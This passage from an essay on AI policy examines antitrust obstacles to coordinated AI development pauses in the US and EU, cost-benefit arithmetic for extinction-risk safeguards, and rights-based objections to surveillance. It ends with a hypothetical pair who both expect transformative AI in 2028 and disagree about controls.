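The Justice Department and the FTC could at least issue guidance quickly. In 2000 they published general guidelines on how competitors could work together, and they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several others asked for guidance on AI security or safety. New guidelines could explain which information companies may share and when the agencies would judge a pause under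 the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan, though the answer often takes months.

Cybersecurity provides a precedent for moving from guidance to an exemption. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies remained nervous, because the statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. Just Security's article treats this as a model for AI. It is a good model for sharing information but a poor one for pauses, because a pause keeps products from customers and warning a competitor about a hacker doesn't.

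| | Exemption | Guidance | Legal duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to pause | The companies | The companies | Congress or a regulator |
| Protection from private lawsuits | Good, if the companies can prove they meet the conditions | Little | Strong, for whatever the law requires |
| Effect on companies that refuse to join | None | None | They must pause too |
| What it takes | An act of Congress | A decision by the two agencies | An act of Congress |
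| Main danger | Collusion that outsiders can't see | Companies rely on it and lose in court | Arbitrary or politically biased decisions |

The executive branch can't simply grant the waiver that Amodei wants. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for price-fixing even if federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who join a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the law mainly to secure supplies in an emergency, so an agreement to produce less would fit it badly.

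A legal duty is the best basis for an actual pause. Suppose Congress required any developer whose model failed a specified biological-weapons test to stop work on it until the safeguards passed. Developers wouldn't need an agreement with one another, so a reckless company couldn't gain by staying out of one. Antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby openly for such a law. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. It would carry many of the dangers of licensing, though courts and legislatures could hold a regulator to account more easily than they could a private group of competitors.

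A new legal duty to share test results and warnings about attacks seems excessive. Guidance would be enough for most of this sharing, and a narrow exemption would reassure companies that still feared lawsuits. The argument for also letting companies decide among themselves when to stop is much weaker, and depends on whether Congress would otherwise fail to act in time.

### How European law differs

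The European Union's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", so an agreement to pause AI development would plainly raise a problem. But Article 101 has no strict equivalent of per se illegality. Companies can in principle justify any agreement by showing that:

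1. it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
3. the restrictions are indispensable;
4. enough competition remains.

A pause limited to models that had failed a serious test might meet some of these conditions, since consumers also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer joined. The EU also has a regulation that exempts many joint research projects, but a pause fits it poorly because the regulation, in a passage Felstead quotes, justifies such projects partly by the "quicker launch" of new products.

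European regulators have punished companies for jointly holding back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a stronger defence than the carmakers, because they would be holding back a technology that might harm the public rather than one that would have protected it. They would still have to prove that the danger was real and that a weaker restriction wouldn't have worked.

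An American antitrust exemption wouldn't protect companies in Europe. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue, or $6.5 billion for one with revenue of $65 billion. A pause covering models sold in both the United States and Europe would therefore need a legal basis in both places.

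## How the camps weigh the same costs

A government deciding whether to let AI companies pause together, or to make them check their customers, has to weigh a loss of competition or privacy against a lower chance of catastrophe. Economists' standard method for making such comparisons favours safeguards more strongly than many people would expect. Some objections to the method would remain even with much better data.

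### The break-even calculation

When US agencies assess a safety rule, they value each life it saves at roughly $10 million. The figure comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists estimate these amounts by asking people, or by measuring how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work.

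Now take a safeguard that costs the world $50 billion a year. At $10 million a life, human extinction would be a loss of:

8 billion × $10 million = $80 quadrillion, or $8 × 10^16.

The safeguard breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by:

$50 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 0.000000625, or about 6 in 10 million.

For someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 1,000, compute monitoring needs to remove only 1/1,600 of that risk to justify its costs. Even someone quite sceptical of monitoring could believe it would do that much. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born.

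The exact dollar value placed on a life hardly matters. People in poorer countries can't pay as much as Americans to avoid the same risk, but valuing each life at $1 million raises the break-even figure to only about 6 in a million. Counting only 330 million Americans, at $10 million each, raises it to about 15 in a million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more careful version of this argument. They consider a $400 billion American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Their calculation has three steps:

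1. The programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Because the benefit might come only after ten years, they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

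However, they set aside at most $10 billion of the $400 billion for research on AI safety and governance. That research doesn't require anyone to show a passport or hand over private data. Their argument therefore supports spending money to reduce the danger more clearly than it supports watching or excluding people, whose losses aren't counted in the $400 billion.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets even larger numbers from an economic model. In rough terms, he multiplies how well spending works, how big the risk is and how much people value the rest of their lives. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption at the usual price. If the risk is 1 per cent, and spending 1 per cent more would lower it by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its size, the result is:

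0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018.

A simpler calculation would justify spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk, or more than $500 billion a year in the United States. In the full model, Jones's main assumptions justify spending 15.8 per cent, and the average over many simulations is above 8 per cent. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. The case for spending fails mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

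### Whether the safeguard lowers the risk

The most uncertain number is how well the spending works. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised an earlier version of Jones's paper for tackling an important problem despite "huge uncertainty" about the numbers. Accepting that uncertainty is reasonable for a research budget, because a failed project mostly wastes money. It is less reasonable for a mandatory rule, because a bad rule can make the danger worse. For example, a licence that delayed careful developers and missed a reckless one could make a catastrophe more likely.

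A safeguard could also make catastrophe less likely but lasting tyranny more likely, if officials used the powers it gave them to stay in office. The same arithmetic then counts against the safeguard. In the invented example below, life under a lasting tyranny loses a quarter of its value.

| Effect of the safeguard in one year | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction falls by 20 in 10 million | +$160 billion |
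| Cost of running it | −$50 billion |
| Chance of lasting tyranny rises by 55 in 10 million | −$110 billion |
| Total | 0 |

If the safeguard raises the annual chance of tyranny by about 1 in 180,000, its whole benefit is cancelled. Nobody can estimate political risk that precisely, so the calculation can't show whether the safeguard is worth having.

Supporters can reply that doing nothing also carries a risk of tyranny, because a company or government might use unregulated AI to seize power. That is true, so the last row should contain the difference between the risk of tyranny with safeguards and the risk without them, which could be a benefit if safeguards lower the risk. But calculating that difference requires two guesses instead of one. Counting future generations doesn't settle the comparison either, because a tyranny that lasted for centuries would also harm them.

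### When the probabilities are guesses

A critic could say that this kind of argument can justify almost anything. Suppose an official claims that checking the identity of every chatbot user would cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a million. At $10 million a life, that reduction would be worth $80 billion a year, and nobody could prove the official wrong. A safeguard that barely broke even in the first example would prevent less than one extinction in a million years, on average, so nobody would learn from experience whether it worked.

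The problem gets worse for longtermists who think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to do far more about catastrophes, say this argument "overshoots". It would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters would reject such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based largely on what people now alive would pay.

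The danger doesn't look minuscule to people who work on AI. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the average was above 10 per cent. Shulman and Thornley caution that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes of wording. A 10 per cent risk is a good reason to look hard for measures that work, but even a perfect estimate of the risk wouldn't show how much a particular safeguard, such as identity checks, reduces it.

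A better reply is to leave extinction out of the calculation wherever possible, as Shulman and Thornley do for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so a measure that cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This estimate is much less speculative because a pandemic of that size has already happened.

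The same approach works for some AI safeguards. Amodei fears a cyberattack by AI agents that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $500 billion, a rule costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.2 percentage points. A rule costing $50 billion a year would have to cut it by 10 points, which is a lot to expect. So the risk of cyberattacks alone may justify a cheap measure, but the case for an expensive one probably depends on the chance of something much worse.

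### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle is to avoid whatever might do terrible harm, even when nobody knows the probabilities. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong form of this principle is paralysing, because regulating and failing to regulate can both be dangerous. A person who fears extinction and a person who fears tyranny can each cite it against the other. Sunstein accepts a narrower version for potential catastrophes, in which a government pays particular attention to the worst outcomes but also weighs the costs of avoiding them. That version helps when the worst outcomes are all on one side, which may not be the case in AI policy.

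Delay can also lead to deaths, because if AI produces new cures, some people will die waiting for them. In expected deaths, a delay that loses 80,000 lives is as bad as a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people. Jones cites his earlier finding that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. He also cites economists who think it may be best to speed up growth, so that people are rich enough to afford more protection sooner.

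Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, as summarised in the forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, is that continued technological progress without safeguards will give malicious people the means to cause a catastrophe. If this is true, he thinks societies should consider watching everybody in real time. The essay objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

The case for universal surveillance depends on a future in which almost anyone could make a dangerous pathogen. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 such people, and persuading half of them to change their minds would leave 4,000. Deterrence wouldn't be enough if any one of them could succeed alone. But far fewer people have the skill and equipment to make a pathogen than might want to use one. As long as that remains true, a government can screen people who work with dangerous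 materials and leave everyone else alone.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that universal surveillance would be good overall, and he acknowledges that it could help despots. But he argues that a society might have only hours or days between learning of an easy way to kill millions and having to stop people from using it, which is far too short to build a monitoring system. It could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. The danger is that a later government could switch it on in a panic or out of malice.

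### Rights as limits

Many civil libertarians refuse to treat privacy and freedom as costs to add up, because they think a right rules out some actions even when the total benefit would be large. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this view in 1974, writing that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains his reasoning. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but when a government makes one person suffer to help others, the person who suffers gains nothing in return.

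Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on how people may pursue any goal, including protecting rights. Nobody may kill an innocent person, even to stop someone else from murdering three. By similar reasoning, a government may not search everybody's private conversations just because the searches would probably prevent a larger number of wrongs.

Some AI safeguards don't sacrifice anyone for others. If a company is about to release a model that endangers millions of people, inspecting the company stops it from imposing that danger on them. But an ordinary user whose conversations an official reads may have endangered nobody. Someone who accepts side constraints can therefore support strict rules for a few developers and still oppose searching everyone else. This is a more useful reply to Nozick than the usual one, that the victims of a catastrophe have rights too. His example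 is meant to answer that objection, since the three murder victims also have rights.

In a footnote, Nozick raised the possibility that rights might give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". An engineered pandemic would surely qualify, but a one in a million chance of one is harder to judge. If every small chance of horror suspends people's rights, the rights protect almost nothing. Limiting the exception to large, well-supported chances means someone has to decide how large, and applying that limit again depends on guessed probabilities.

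In one chapter, Nozick suggests that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries if they fully compensate that person. This works for a researcher who loses access to a model and gets free compute elsewhere, but not for a dissident whose identity leaks from a cloud company's files, because no payment would restore their safety. Nozick wasn't consistent about this, and elsewhere he insisted on consent regardless of compensation.

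In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) considers whether people can enjoy any rights at all without security. If they can't, protecting them from catastrophe might come before protecting their privacy. But in *Safety and security*, Waldron argues that security is more than staying alive, since people also want to pursue careers, raise families and make plans without constant fear. On that definition, a woman who stops asking a chatbot about her illness because officials might read the conversation has lost some security as well as some privacy.

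Waldron also thinks governments should take fear seriously even when it is exaggerated, because fear is part of being insecure. But he warns that if people would feel safe only after the government had locked up every young Muslim man, calming them would do terrible harm to others. People who fear AI also deserve a serious answer, but not every restriction that would make them feel better.

### Whether there is a trade-off, and who pays

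Arguments about "balancing" liberty and security usually assume that more of one means less of the other. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend this assumption by arguing that advanced democracies rarely miss a chance to improve one without reducing the other. Macdonald (2009) replies in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* that governments regularly miss such chances. Years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials still left about 95 per cent of shipping containers entering the country uninspected. Inspecting more would have cost money but restricted liberty very little.

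AI companies have also missed less intrusive ways to get the same protection, as Anthropic did when it first insisted on storing business customers' conversations. When such a way exists, the two camps have no reason to argue about how much privacy to give up for safety.

A measure can also take away liberty without adding much security. After the 2001 attacks, Britain allowed the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects but not of British ones. In 2004 eight of nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against this. If the country could deal with dangerous citizens without locking them up indefinitely, it could presumably do the same with foreigners. The Commerce Department's order barring foreigners from Mythos is open to the same objection.

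Both cases also show that the people who lose liberty may be a small group with little influence. Macdonald notes that Waldron objects to the idea of balance partly because talk of "our" liberty and "our" security hides the fact that most people gain a little safety while a few, often from ethnic minorities, lose a lot of freedom.

Expected-value calculations make it easy to overlook unfairness to the people a safeguard harms by mistake. Suppose a safeguard wrongly cuts 10,000 innocent people off from an AI service, and each loses $5,000. To outweigh their combined loss of $50 million, the safeguard would need to cut extinction risk by only another 6 in 10 billion. But compensating all of them would add just 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $50 billion safeguard, so a government couldn't plausibly refuse on the grounds that fairness was too expensive. Money wouldn't help everyone, though, and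 people might still need a quick way to appeal.

### What people are willing to give up

The survey of AI researchers measured how worried they were, not what they would sacrifice. The value that government agencies put on a life comes closer, but it measures only what people would pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, while European ones tend to ask people directly. Someone who turns down that extra pay shows that they would give up money for safety, but not how much privacy they would give up.

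The pandemic shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a deadly threat. Jones notes that individuals substantially cut their own economic activity, and he cites an earlier estimate that society would have been willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 per cent. But that estimate is based on the price of a life, so it doesn't measure the value of privacy either. People who choose to stay at home can also go out again the next day, whereas a monitoring law would bind them whether or not they agreed. Majority support for such a law wouldn't answer Nozick's objection, because a majority can't consent for the minority.

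### Two people who expect powerful AI in 2028

People who agree about when powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about controlling it, so timing may not be the main reason the camps disagree. For example, two people, Nadia and Tom, could both be certain in December 2026 that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive in 2028. Both could also think it might kill millions of people. Nadia could still want strong controls on AI while Tom opposes them.

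Tom can no longer call catastrophe a distant distraction, and Nadia can no longer accuse him of underestimating the technology. They also have less reason to argue about how quickly a compute threshold will go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will still take about 10^25 in two years, which is far beyond most start-ups.

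Nadia and Tom also can't wait for privacy-preserving chip meters, which would not be in enough chips until 2032 at the earliest. Scher and Thiergart examined ways to check compliance in 2024 and found that most needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one device for existing chips in under two years, but installing it would take longer. Inspectors could visit data centres almost immediately, so for the next two years Nadia and Tom are mostly choosing between human inspectors, billing records and no checks.

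Other disagreements survive.

| Question | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do you trust to enforce the rules? | Even a flawed government is safer than companies in a race | Officials who have already punished a company unfairly will do it again |
| Are some measures always wrong? | Almost none, if the alternative is millions of deaths | Searching people who are under no suspicion |
| Who should bear the cost? | Everyone benefits, so a few may have to lose more | Nobody should lose much without compensation and an appeal |
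| Who has to prove their case? | The developer, before releasing a model | The government, before restricting one |
| Which mistake is harder to undo? | Releasing a dangerous model | Creating a power that officials won't give up |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly divided. Suppose Nadia and Tom both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a licence would do more good than harm. Nadia would require the licence and Tom wouldn't, although they agree on every fact. If they had ten years, they could first try it on a few companies. If they had only two, writing the rule and running a one-year trial would take most of that time, so waiting for better evidence would be close to choosing Tom's policy.

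Reversibility is where the short deadline affects them most, and it pushes them apart. Suppose a government with a certain monitoring power has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of using it to entrench itself. Over two years the chance is 0.2 per cent, but over fifty years it is:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9 per cent.

In ordinary times, Nadia could therefore offer Tom a power that expires after two years. He would give up some liberty temporarily in exchange for protection during the most dangerous period. She could also argue for a pause, using a finding cited by Jones that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

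Tom can apply the same reasoning to the power itself. If AI can soon do the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, whoever controls the strongest systems in 2028 may never have to give them up. A temporary power could become permanent because nobody would be left to enforce its expiry. The current US president's term runs until January 2029, so Tom also knows which administration would run the American controls, whereas with a distant date he would be worrying about governments in general. People who distrust that administration may now want fewer controls than they would with a later date, even though they expect more danger.

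*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests developing control tools for chips now and letting governments choose later whether to use them. Nadia would see this as insurance. Tom might accept it if several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could activate the tools. But the paper warns that careless design could help governments increase surveillance, and two years is very little time to design them carefully.

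Tom and Nadia might find it easier to agree on inspections of the few largest developers, because inspections can be stopped and ordinary users would hardly notice them. They would still argue about when to end them. Tom would want the inspectors' powers to lapse before AI could help anyone keep them, perhaps by the middle of 2028, but Nadia thinks that is when the inspectors would be needed most.
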